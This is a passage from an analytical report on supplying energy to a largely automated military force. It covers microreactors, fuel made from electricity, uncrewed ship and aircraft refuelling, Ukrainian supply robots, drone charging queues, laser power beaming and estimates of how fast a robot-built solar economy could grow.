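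The daily output of about 65,000 kWh would go a very long way with small machines. The table ignores charging losses.

| Load | Energy per day (kWh) | Number the reactors could supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One charge of a small quadcopter battery | 0.1 | 650,000 |
| Ground robot driving 10 km over soft ground | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Humanoid robot working 8 hours | 3.7 | 17,500 |
| Patriot air-defence battery | 2,400 | 27 |

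In a year, the three reactors would generate about three-quarters of the electricity that Ukraine's whole fleet of small drones needs under the higher estimate. But those drones fly from thousands of positions, and a reactor can supply only the places that a cable or a charged battery can reach. At 0.2 kWh per kilogram, batteries holding one day's output would weigh more than 320 tonnes, while the diesel needed to generate the same electricity weighs 14 tonnes. For distant teams with their own generators, continuing to deliver fuel would be much easier than delivering charged batteries.

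The reactors would also produce far more power than a fighting unit needs. They would replace about 40 times as much diesel as the Stryker brigade's generators burned in the Army study. Nearly all of the brigade's fuel went into vehicles that cannot plug in. Microreactors suit large bases with radars, computers and air conditioning.

### Making jet fuel from electricity

A reactor cannot fuel a jet directly because it produces only heat and electricity, and batteries are too heavy for most military aircraft. A base could use the electricity to make liquid fuel, but this takes a great deal of energy.

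The plant would first split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It would also have to collect carbon dioxide, most likely from the air. It would turn the carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and react that with hydrogen over a catalyst to make long chains of carbon and hydrogen, a step that some of Germany's wartime fuel plants used with gas from coal. Finally it would crack the longest chains and distil the result. For each link in a chain, written CH₂, the overall reaction is roughly

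CO₂ + 3H₂ → CH₂ + 2H₂O.

Making a litre of jet fuel takes about 0.34 kilograms of hydrogen and 2.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Producing the hydrogen takes about 18 kWh, and the plant would have to draw in more than 3,000 cubic metres of air to collect that much carbon dioxide. Including capture, compression and losses, a reasonable estimate of the total is 25 kWh per litre, but the fuel releases less than 10 kWh when it burns.

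If all the electricity from the three reactors went into fuel, they would produce

65,000 ÷ 25 = 2,600 litres a day,

or about 690 gallons. That would fill one Reaper drone, or keep an F-16 in the air for an hour or two. It is a tenth of what the Stryker brigade burned. Making all the fuel that the American military used in 2022 would take 33 gigawatts around the clock, more than a third of the output of every nuclear plant in the United States.

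In 2014 the US Naval Research Laboratory flew a model aeroplane on fuel it had made from carbon dioxide and hydrogen extracted from seawater, so the chemistry works. But a fuel plant on a base would have pumps, catalysts, hot columns and explosive gas, and would need much the same workers as a small refinery. Such a plant might make sense on an island where fuel for a few drones was worth almost any price.

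### Who operates, guards and repairs the reactor

Developers want to run microreactors with few or no people on site. The Pentagon's original request for Project Pele asked for a reactor that would need only a minimal staff to monitor it and would stay safe without anyone at the controls. Passive cooling makes this more practical in a small reactor because operators usually don't have to act to keep it safe after a fault.

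The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, is moving in the same direction. A rule it finalised in 2026 reduces the need for individual operator licences at plants where core safety functions do not rely on people, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). On 1 May the agency proposed a separate rule for microreactors that aims to cut licensing time to 6 to 12 months, according to another law firm, Pillsbury (2026). The proposal would let applicants design reactors for off-site or autonomous operation. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, POWER Magazine reported. Reactors that depend on operators would have their own licensing requirements.

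The Maryland Attorney General and other states welcomed new ways to license reactors but reminded the NRC that it still had to provide reasonable assurance of public safety. The microreactor rule was apparently not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under Trump's order to speed up licensing. That rule lets companies use evidence from Energy Department and military reactors when they apply for commercial licences.

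The Army, not the NRC, will license the Janus reactors. It is trying to keep its process close to the NRC's so that companies can later sell the same designs to civilian customers, but it could still allow remote operation earlier.

Most of the labour would remain even without operators, because someone has to guard uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. One guard post needs about five people to cover every shift. Two posts for three one-megawatt reactors would therefore take about ten guards, or more than three per megawatt, compared with 0.6 staff of all kinds per megawatt at a large nuclear plant. A base that already has guards might spare them more easily, and an automated force could use cameras and armed robots instead.

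Mechanics can reach the turbine, generator and electrical equipment, which are outside the shielding, but they cannot simply open the core. A serious fault in the core would probably mean shutting the reactor down permanently or waiting for a specialist crew with remote tools. Robots would have an advantage over people in this work, though strong radiation also damages electronics. In 1961 an operator at an experimental Army reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod out too far by hand while reassembling the equipment after a shutdown, a job that an automatic system for running the reactor would not have done. The resulting explosion killed all three people on duty.

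Refuelling and removing the reactor also require a trained crew. Waksman said the Army was working on an agreement under which the Energy Department would remove the radioactive waste and none would be stored on the bases long term. The United States has no permanent repository for used reactor fuel. The Navy ran a small reactor in Antarctica from 1962 to 1972, and afterwards had to ship out the reactor and thousands of tonnes of contaminated rock and soil.

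### Attack, cost and enriched uranium

Critics of mobile reactors worry most about missiles. TRISO particles can survive great heat, but an explosion could break some of them and scatter others across the base. The reactor would also be a single target that takes years to replace, whereas a base with ten diesel generators can lose one and carry on. Other critics argue more generally that reactors are riskier than other energy sources. Waksman replied that these reactors are small, will shut down safely if something fails, and will go onto bases only if the Army is certain they are safe. A safe shutdown helps more against accidents than against attacks. The first five bases are in the United States, where missile attack is much less likely, but a reactor near the fighting would need buried walls, air defences and enough diesel generators to take over if it stopped.

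An automated force might take more risk with a reactor, since contamination that forced people to leave would not necessarily stop its robots, though the force would still lose the reactor's electricity.

Cost is the other common objection, which ABC News' *Army plans to build nuclear microreactors at five bases* (2026) reported along with the Army's replies. TechRadar's *Nuclear 'batteries' cost $110 million a piece* gives a figure that is simply $2.2 billion divided by 20 reactors. It leaves out the companies' own money and treats a one-megawatt reactor like one twenty times as powerful. Radiant's agreement gives a better idea of the price of a small one, at up to $750 million for up to 15 reactors, or $50 million each. If three of them ran for 20 years, the cost would be

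$150 million ÷ (23.7 million kWh × 20) = $0.32 per kWh.

A diesel generator makes about 15 kWh from a gallon, so its fuel alone would cost as much as the reactor's electricity once delivered diesel reached $4.80 a gallon. This comparison understates the reactor's cost because it omits new fuel, guards, repairs and removal, though it also spreads the cost of developing the design over only the first 15 reactors. At a remote post where delivered diesel costs tens of dollars a gallon, a microreactor could supply power for much less. On a base in Georgia, where grid electricity costs about 10 cents per kWh, the Army would be paying mainly for protection against a long blackout.

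Fuel supply may limit the programme before cost does. *Army selects 5 companies to build nuclear microreactors on bases* (Novelly, 2026) noted that the plans came during a shortage of uranium enrichment. For years, Russia was the only commercial supplier of fuel enriched to nearly 20 percent. The Pentagon avoided the problem for Pele by diluting highly enriched uranium from government stocks, but those stocks are limited.

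BWXT's 20-megawatt reactor shows how much uranium a larger programme would need. It would split roughly 80 kilograms of uranium if it ran at 90 percent of capacity for about four years between refuellings. If it could split a tenth of the uranium in its core, each load would be about 800 kilograms. An American demonstration plant in Ohio was producing about 900 kilograms a year in 2025, so one load would have taken most of a year's output.

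Enriched uranium is at least easy to store. A load of that size would replace more than 150 million litres of diesel and weighs less than a small car, not counting the coatings, graphite and shipping casks, which add a good deal of weight. A force could stockpile enough before a war to run a few bases for decades. To keep adding reactors, it would need its own mines, enrichment plants and fuel factories.

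## Machines that refuel and recharge other machines

People usually refuel or recharge a vehicle by hand. Machines have done both jobs, some in tests and some in daily use, though people often still handled the other end of the transfer.

### Fuelling a ship with nobody aboard

Navy ships refuel while moving. A supply ship steams alongside, and the crews pass a light rope across and use it to pull over heavier lines and a hose. Sailors on the receiving ship then guide the end of the hose into a fuel socket. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to handle the lines and hose. Putting sailors aboard for an hour to do it is dangerous in rough seas, and the designers would have to make the whole ship safe for them.

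DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, worked on automated refuelling at sea for Defiant, a 180-foot ship with no provision for people. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) describes a first trial with two other experimental ships. Mariner acted as the supply ship, and Ranger carried a receiving station like Defiant's. The equipment passed the first line across, connected the refuelling probe and received water pumped from Mariner. Both ships had people aboard, but those on Ranger only watched.

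Defiant repeated the exercise off Port Hueneme, California, in September 2025 with nobody aboard. It again took on water instead of fuel, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. The supply ship, the Melissa C, had a crew, according to a DARPA photo caption. DARPA had kept the procedure close to the standard one so that the crews of existing supply ships could learn it easily.

Water is a fair substitute for diesel in a mechanical test. It is nearly a fifth heavier, so it puts at least as much load on the hose and pump. But testers can't use it to learn what happens if fuel spills with nobody there to clean it up.

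Defiant had sailed 1,100 nautical miles in five days to reach Port Hueneme, and it covered another 1,000 by the end of that month. Engineers then spent the winter making it more reliable. It returned to sea in February 2026, and in late March it was in final acceptance trials for its navigation and machinery software. DARPA wants such a ship to run for up to a year without human intervention, so these voyages are a small fraction of the goal. The agency now regards reliability without a crew as the hardest problem.

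The Navy gave the Colorado company Stratom a first-phase contract to study whether a robotic system could refuel uncrewed vessels with less reliance on crewed ships, according to Rocking Robots' *Stratom awarded Navy contract to develop autonomous refueling system*.

### A tanker with no pilot on board

The MQ-25 Stingray is an uncrewed jet that will refuel fighters flying from aircraft carriers. It trails a hose with a basket on the end, and the receiving aircraft flies a probe into the basket. A prototype first passed fuel to a Navy fighter on 4 June 2021. Janes (2021) reported that it transferred 325 of the 500 pounds of fuel available during a four-and-a-half-hour flight. The fighter's pilot flew as close as 20 feet behind the drone, according to AJC, and then made the connection, which was harder than the tanker's task of flying steadily.

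The first operational MQ-25 taxied, took off, flew for two hours and landed by itself on 25 April 2026. According to Boeing's *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight* (2026), pilots on the ground planned the route, pressed a few buttons and watched over the flight, and they could have changed or aborted it.

In September the Navy placed a $562 million order for three production MQ-25A aircraft and parts for three more. Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) gives 2029 as the start of deliveries. Each aircraft must be able to deliver 14,000 to 16,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the carrier. That is more than forty times what the prototype transferred in 2021, and roughly enough to fill the internal tanks of one Super Hornet fighter.

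The next month an aircraft carrier in the Pacific used a satellite link to control an MQ-25 at Boeing's site in Illinois, more than 2,100 miles away. Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) describes this as a test of procedures and networks and mentions no transfer of fuel. The prototype went aboard a carrier in December 2021 so crews could practise moving it around the deck, but the operational version has not yet been to sea. In November Boeing and the Navy were preparing its first trip to a carrier, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

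Sailors on the carrier's deck will presumably fuel the MQ-25 by hand, as they do every other aircraft. The Navy mainly gains fighters, because the Super Hornets that now do the in-flight refuelling could go back to carrying weapons.

Software can also fly the receiving aircraft. In April 2015 the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed Navy jet, took fuel from a crewed tanker. University of Maryland's *Aircraft May Refuel Themselves* (2026) describes a lighter guidance system that needs only one camera. Its average error was close to zero at 5 to 17 feet and under ten inches at up to 45 feet. That seems accurate enough, since the basket on the tanker's fuel hose is about two feet across, though a real basket swings in rough air. An uncrewed tanker could probably refuel an uncrewed fighter once the Navy has tested them together.

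### Supply robots and refuelling arms

Ukraine has by far the most experience of uncrewed delivery on land. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives monthly figures from the army's DELTA system. Ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August, or about 800 a day. If each carried 100 kilograms, they could have moved about 80 tonnes a day. The figures don't show how much of the cargo was batteries or fuel.

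*Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that supply and evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in the units with the most robots. It relies partly on *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026), a study by Bidochko, a Kyiv policy researcher. In November, EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reported one battalion commander's estimate of that share for the Third Army Corps. Other formations may be well behind. People still load and unload the robots and steer most of them by remote control.

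The robots are also easy to hit. Ukraine's drone units struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 by mid-September, including over 500 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). By 24 November the count had passed 4,000, or about 15 a day since the earlier announcement. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, noted that the Ukrainian General Staff had a lower total, 3,213 since 2022. The larger number may include robots that were only damaged, or count a robot more than once if several drones hit it.

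Ukraine also claimed that these losses had forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. If so, Russia could fall back on people when it ran short of robots, but a fully automated force would need a large reserve of machines.

American efforts have concentrated on bigger trucks. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025) describes "leader-follower" convoys, in which a person drives the first truck and the others follow by themselves. The Army began fitting heavy supply trucks with robotic driving kits in 2017. By July 2025 it had moved on to commercial software, and two companies were building prototypes under a programme that began with plans to convert 41 trucks. In a convoy like those in Iraq, with sixteen fuel trucks and 48 people on the ground, leader-follower driving would remove at most fifteen people.

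Fully driverless trucks already work continuously for energy companies in the Permian Basin, the big oil region of Texas and New Mexico. They use private roads, which are much easier to drive on than a track across a battlefield.

Robot arms can handle fuel nozzles. Stratom launched one called RAPID in August 2022. *Stratom launches autonomous ground vehicle refueling solution* (Oitzman, 2022) showed it holding a hose beside a military vehicle. The arm finds its target with cameras and can change nozzles to supply liquid fuel, high-pressure gas or electricity, according to Robotics Business Review. It carries its own generator. The Air Force tested a different robot at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for refuelling parked aircraft, a job that airmen sometimes do with the engines running. The robot could connect itself to the aircraft and pump fuel, but a person controlled it remotely, according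 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Robotic Refueling System Scores Another Test Success*.

Neither robot seems to have become standard equipment, perhaps because it would save so little work. Suppose each of a Stryker brigade's 300 armoured vehicles needs five minutes at the nozzle every day. That adds up to

300 × 5 ÷ 60 = 25 hours,

or about three people working eight-hour shifts. An army with people to spare has little reason to buy robot arms for this. A force without people would have to buy them, because none of its vehicles could refuel otherwise.

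### Docks, battery swaps and power lines

Companies already sell docks that recharge small drones automatically. DJI's Dock 3, which went on sale in 2025, is a weatherproof box that opens to let a drone land, charges it and launches it again. It charges the battery from 15 to 95 percent in 27 minutes and can be mounted on a vehicle. The Israeli company Airobotics makes a larger station in which a robotic arm swaps the battery instead. People still install these stations, plan or approve the flights, clean the equipment and replace worn propellers and batteries. Most docks also accept only one or two models of drone, so they could not charge all the different batteries in a Ukrainian dugout.

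Some humanoid robots can change their own batteries. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH released a video of its Walker S2 walking up to a rack, pulling a battery out of its back and inserting a charged one, in about three minutes. The robot has two batteries, so it stays on during the swap. UBTECH began delivering the model in quantity that November. A humanoid that ran for five hours between swaps would spend only 1 percent of its time on them. The video shows the robot on a clean, flat floor, and the rack still needs a supply of electricity.

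In 2024 a drone developed by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark flew up to an overhead power line, gripped the cable and charged from the magnetic field around it. It did this five times in a little over two hours of operation. The method works only while alternating current is flowing in the line, so it would fail in a blackout. Such drones could recharge at many places along an intact grid, perhaps including some in enemy territory.

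### The queue at a charging vehicle

The US Army has studied how hundreds of small drones could recharge at uncrewed ground vehicles, under a research plan described in Tech Briefs (2021). Each drone could fly for about 26 minutes, so a swarm that took off together might also return together, and soldiers would have to carry a few thousand batteries to keep it flying. The researchers hoped the drones would instead charge wirelessly while hovering around the vehicle. This would be much less efficient than landing first, because the charger would have to supply the power used for hovering before it could add any charge to the battery. Five years later, American soldiers with light vehicles were still charging drone batteries themselves in an exercise in Louisiana.

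Take an uncrewed vehicle with 12 charging pads. Suppose each drone flies for 25 minutes and then charges for 75, and ignore the time it takes to land and leave. If the pads are always full, the average number of drones in the air is

pads × flight time ÷ charging time = 12 × 25 ÷ 75 = 4.

The four drones in the air and the twelve on the pads make a fleet of 16. Any more drones would only wait on the ground. Keeping 60 in the air would take 180 pads and 240 drones.

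Now suppose 60 drones land together at the vehicle with 12 pads.

| Drones | Start charging after | Ready to fly after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–12 | 0 | 1 h 15 min |
| 13–24 | 1 h 15 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 25–36 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 45 min |
| 37–48 | 3 h 45 min | 5 h |
| 49–60 | 5 h | 6 h 15 min |

The average wait for a pad is two and a half hours. Each drone in the queue needs enough charge left to fly onto a pad; otherwise a robot or person has to lift it there.

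The limit is the number of pads, not energy. With the 77 watt-hour battery of a Mavic 3 and charging losses of 10 percent, all 60 charges take about 5 kWh, which a diesel generator could make from less than two litres of fuel. The 12 pads together draw only about 800 watts. The simplest remedy is to stagger the takeoffs. One pad becomes free every 6.25 minutes on average, so if 16 drones took off one at a time at that interval, four would always be in the air and none would have to wait for a pad.

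Faster charging helps a great deal. If the drones could charge in 27 minutes, as in DJI's dock, the same pads would keep about 11 in the air and clear the queue of 60 in two and a quarter hours. The pads would draw a little over 2 kilowatts, which is still a small load for a vehicle.

Swapping batteries helps mainly when many drones must launch within a short time. An arm that needed two minutes per drone could get all 60 into the air in two hours, provided the vehicle carried 60 charged spares, which would weigh about 20 kilograms. But recharging those batteries on 12 chargers would take over six hours. Unless the vehicle received charged batteries from elsewhere, it could keep no more than four drones in the air on average over a whole day, however fast the arm was.

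### Power sent by laser

A drone that received power in flight would not have to queue. DARPA (2025) reported tests in New Mexico in which a laser delivered more than 800 watts for 30 seconds to a receiver 8.6 kilometres away. A curved mirror inside the receiver spread the beam over dozens of solar cells. The best earlier result with published figures was 230 watts at 1.7 kilometres.

The energy involved was tiny. The record transmission delivered

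800 W × 30 s = 24,000 joules, or 6.7 watt-hours,

about 9 percent of one Mavic battery. All the tests together transferred a little over a megajoule, enough for about three and a half such batteries. Both the laser and the receiver were on the ground, where the air is thickest, so a beam pointed upwards should lose less.

DARPA measured an efficiency of more than 20 percent from laser light to electricity, but only at shorter distances. At 20 percent, supplying 1 kilowatt of electricity takes 5 kilowatts of light. A laser that turns 40 percent of its electricity into light would need 12.5 kilowatts of electricity to produce that much, and a diesel generator would burn about four litres of fuel an hour to run it. Charging a battery by cable would take less than a tenth as much fuel. Beaming could still be worthwhile if it let the generator and its fuel stay well behind the front.

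In 2026, PowerLight Technologies, a company in Washington State, used a laser to beam power to a fixed-wing military drone in flight over an Air Force range in South Carolina. GeekWire reported that the system tracked the drone at up to 5,000 feet and kept it flying for hours. The laser delivered nearly a kilowatt, according to UAS Vision's *Kraus Hamdani Demonstrates Extended-Endurance UAS Flight Using Wireless Power Beaming*. The distance was less than a fifth of DARPA's record, but keeping a drone in the air for hours is more impressive than delivering power on the ground for 30 seconds.

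Laser-charging receivers are improving too. *Laser wireless charging could keep drones airborne indefinitely* (Tom's Hardware) reports a conversion efficiency of 38.49 percent for a new receiver. In July, *Lasers could recharge drones in mid-air to extend flying time* (Carey, 2026) described a prototype receiver under the wing of a model that stayed on the ground.

Cloud, smoke and hills block a laser. Microwaves pass through cloud but spread out more, so they need large antennas. BAE Systems plans to try microwave power on PHASA-35, a solar-powered drone with a 35-metre wingspan that flies in the stratosphere. A BAE subsidiary won a £15.7 million contract for the work, according to *Beamed energy from the ground to keep solar-powered drone airborne 24/7* (Szondy, 2026). Power beaming suits aircraft like PHASA-35 that stay up for days within sight of a transmitter. It would do little for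 an attack drone that makes one short flight, and it could not reach batteries in a cellar.

### Where the labour goes

Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubts that any of this will make armies smaller. In *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, published by War on the Rocks, he argued that automation mostly moves people to other jobs. In June 2022 he travelled with a Ukrainian unit to fly a drone that was officially autonomous. Flying it took eight people and several vehicles, because the drone needed an operator, a technician and a communications specialist, as well as guards to protect them. Other specialists surveyed enemy jamming beforehand and studied the pictures afterwards.

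Ground robots create similar support work. Watling had seen them shoot at targets that were already dead, get stuck at a farm gate and drive into ground too soft to hold them. A machine gun on a tripod needs little more than a battalion's armourer, while a robot with a machine gun also needs mechanics and software technicians. A broken-down robot is too heavy to lift, so the battalion also needs a recovery vehicle with its own crew and maintenance.

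His best-known example is the Reaper. Two people fly it, and a long patrol uses three or four crews. It gathered so many images and signals that by the 2010s one continuous patrol could involve as many as 150 people, at most eight of whom flew the aircraft.

The Reaper is weaker evidence about energy than about intelligence work. The aircraft burns about 530 gallons of fuel a day, which a couple of people with a small tanker truck could supply. Many of the 150 people were also doing work that nobody had done before, so the Air Force was getting more from the patrol in return for the larger staff. Watling noted that automated analysis had since reduced the number, although it was still well above what earlier reconnaissance aircraft had needed. Software will probably reduce it further, since AI is good at looking through images.

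Ukraine's supply robots are the best evidence on the other side, though nobody has published a count of the people behind them. Suppose each mission replaces four people on foot, either carrying 25 kilograms each or sharing a stretcher, and that each of them makes one trip a day. August's 800 or so daily missions would then have replaced about 3,200 people. If a robot makes two trips a day and needs three people to load, steer and repair it, the total is

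800 ÷ 2 × 3 = 1,200 people,

a saving of more than 60 percent. The saving would disappear if each robot needed eight people, as many as went out with Watling's drone. Eight seems too many for a simple cargo robot, but heavy losses would add to the work of preparing replacements.

Most of those 1,200 people would also be in a dugout or a workshop instead of on an exposed path, which may matter more to Ukraine than the reduction in numbers. Better software could take over the steering next. Loading might need only standard crates and a simple lift, but a robot that has thrown a track in a muddy field still needs a person or a much more capable robot to go out and fix it.

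## A robot economy that builds its own solar power

Tanker drones and charging docks only deliver energy that a refinery or power station has already produced. To grow, a force would also need more refineries and power stations, and it would have to build them with energy from the ones it already had. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

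Another part of Binder's work covers only energy and includes a design for solar farms that could double in number in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for estimates of how fast AI with specified abilities could build a particular technology. It cites Binder's solar model as the only public example that came to mind.

### How payback time limits growth

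Energy payback time is the time an energy system takes to produce as much energy as its makers used to build it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (28 kWh) to make, counting everything from the mine onwards, and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all the energy from a field of these panels goes into making more of them, the field grows by about a tenth each day. In general,

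highest growth rate = 1 ÷ payback time, and
shortest doubling time = 0.69 × payback time.

The field could therefore double in 6.9 days, which is the payback time multiplied by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new panels also help to make panels. More robots or cheaper steel would not speed this up, because there would be no energy to use them with.

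The same limit applies to any industry that uses its own products. Steel mills contain steel, and machine tools make the parts of other machine tools. Industries differ in how long they take to produce as much of their product as was used to build them, and in the long run an economy cannot grow faster than its slowest essential industry.

### Which industries are slowest to reproduce themselves

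Binder calculated these times from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. In the model, robots and computers replace workers, factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and equipment that only serves people disappears. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains that companies now choose methods that save labour and use long-lasting equipment, because labour is expensive and interest rates are low. Other methods would make more sense if labour were nearly free.

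The table compares the present mix of fuels with an all-electric economy that runs on today's type of large solar farm.

| Industry | Payback, present technology | Payback, all-electric and solar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power generation | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
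| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

The highest growth rate for the whole economy is 1.15 a year with present technology and 0.48 a year with solar power. The doubling times are

0.69 ÷ 1.15 = 0.60 years, or about 7 months, and
0.69 ÷ 0.48 = 1.44 years, or about 17 months.

Seven months is much longer than the 28-day doubling time that a payback time of 41 days would by itself allow, because each time in the table counts only how much of its own product an industry needs. An oilfield also needs steel, pumps and trucks. If an economy has ten industries, and reproducing each one takes a tenth of a year of output from all ten, then each industry has a payback time of a tenth of a year, but the economy as a whole has a payback time of a full year.

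With present technology, energy is only slightly slower than other industries, with power generation taking one day longer than machine tools. If energy were free, the growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 5.5. Machine tools and steel would be the next limits. Energy matters far more in the solar economy, because power generation alone would hold growth to 0.64 a year even if everything else were free.

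An automated force could grow faster by staying with oil and gas, but not for long. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. At one doubling every seven months, the economy would reach that size in 14 months. Using that much oil would also release a vast amount of carbon dioxide, which might not deter a force without people.

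These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. American industry is much better at making consumer goods than at making the machines that make other machines. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift from consumer goods to machine-making while keeping living standards constant. In this model, energy production, the slowest of the industries critical for growth, could not double within the first two years after full automation. In a two- or three-year war, this slow start would matter more than the growth rate the economy eventually reached.

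A war would also reduce the growth rate, because the model assumes that all output goes into expansion. If weapons and operations took half the output of the solar economy, its growth rate would fall from 0.48 to 0.24 a year, or 2 percent a month. Growth would then stop if an enemy destroyed 2 percent of the economy's power stations and factories each month.

### A similar figure from wages and prices

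Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they called a rough research note. They estimated that robots could double in number in about a year, using today's physical technology but with plenty of AI to control them. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories and their equipment. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. They thought better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, although other costs would lengthen it. They settled on a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

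The second method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months.

But robot makers today set prices expecting to spread the cost of a factory over many years. A rapidly growing robot population would have to keep building new factories and finish them quickly, and accounting for this raised the estimate to between one and two years. Assuming that AI would do the planning and design for free brought it back down to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar gave this method less weight than the first.

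The agreement with Binder is weak evidence about energy, because neither calculation could have revealed an energy shortage. The first method covers only manufacturers' capital and leaves out the power stations, oilfields and transmission lines that supply them. The second assumes that any number of robots and factories can buy electricity at roughly today's price.

Davidson and Hadshar also expected growth to speed up as robots became easier to make, until their number might double in days or weeks. As evidence, they cited fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own. Binder's solar design is a better test of whether energy would allow such speeds, because Binder adds up the materials and the energy needed to make them.

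### A solar farm that lasts one year

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them. Much of that energy went into glass, aluminium and steel that protect the cells for 25 years or more. An economy that doubled every month would have little use for such durable panels. A year after installing them, it would have 4,000 times as much capacity, so it could let them fail.

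Binder therefore designed a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with roughly 12 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel. Machines would unroll it over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The panel has two layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, made of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The top layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. About half the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic.

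A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over the whole day and night. The panel converts a quarter of this to electricity and loses a fifth of that to dirt, heat and wiring, which leaves

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts.

Making a square metre takes 4.08 megajoules, so the panel's payback time is

4,080,000 ÷ 40 = 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

Building the rest of the system takes much more energy than making the panels. The table shows a solar farm 1,000 kilometres from its users, with batteries to supply power at night.

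| Part | Energy to build (megajoules per watt delivered) | Payback (days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Without the long line, the total falls to 4.3 days. An automated force would therefore have a reason to put its factories next to its solar farms, though that would give an enemy more to hit in one place.

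The batteries are iron-air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and the iron rusts again as the battery discharges. The batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them, but iron ore costs almost nothing. A lithium-ion battery wastes much less electricity but takes far more energy to make.

Several parts of this system are not yet made at scale. Pairs of perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but no manufacturer produces nearly enough of them, and moisture destroys them quickly. The panel's moisture barrier would need a faster manufacturing process than the one makers of flexible electronics use now. One catalyst in the battery has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. A simpler catalyst would work but would lower the battery's efficiency to about 50 percent.

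Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude and warned against taking the exact figures too seriously. The total seems more reliable than the individual figures because the energy is spread over many materials. If making the panels took twice as much energy as expected, the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 12.

Making all the fuel that the American military used in 2022 from electricity would take about 33 gigawatts. At 40 watts per square metre, and ignoring losses after the panels, this would require 825 square kilometres of solar film, a square 29 kilometres on each side. The film would weigh about 82,000 tonnes, and robots would have to replace it every year. The site would also have to be sunny, so eastern Ukraine in December would not be suitable.

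### Counting the factories and the delays

The ten-day payback time leaves out the energy needed to make the smelters, chemical plants and trucks used to build the solar farm. This omission hardly matters in a slowly growing economy, where a smelter produces metal for decades, but it matters more in one that doubles every two weeks, where most smelters are only a few weeks old and have made little metal.

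Take the electrolytic cell that makes aluminium for the transmission line. A cell built to last a year takes 2.6 terajoules to build. It produces about 810 tonnes of aluminium in that year, which takes 62 terajoules to make. The energy used to make the aluminium therefore equals the energy used to build the cell after

2.6 ÷ 62 × 365 ≈ 15 days,

or 16 with less rounding. If the average cell is only 16 days old, building the cells doubles the energy cost of the aluminium.

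Binder did this for 36 processes. If g is the growth rate per day, the payback time including factories is

10.4 + 154 × g days.

The second term increases with g because faster growth means younger factories. The highest possible growth rate is the one at which g multiplied by the payback time equals 1, so

154g² + 10.4g = 1, which gives g = 0.054.

That is a doubling time of 13 days. At this rate, about 44 percent of all the energy goes into building factories.

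Delays bring the limit to 16 days. Smelters use energy days before the finished solar farm produces any. The design also assumes that robots build most factories in two to three weeks and the hottest furnaces in up to five. These construction times look very optimistic. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, a famously quick project, took 168 days. If every factory took that long, the same equations would give a doubling time of about 32 days. Binder also got 32 days by assuming factories as expensive as today's, without the extra delays.

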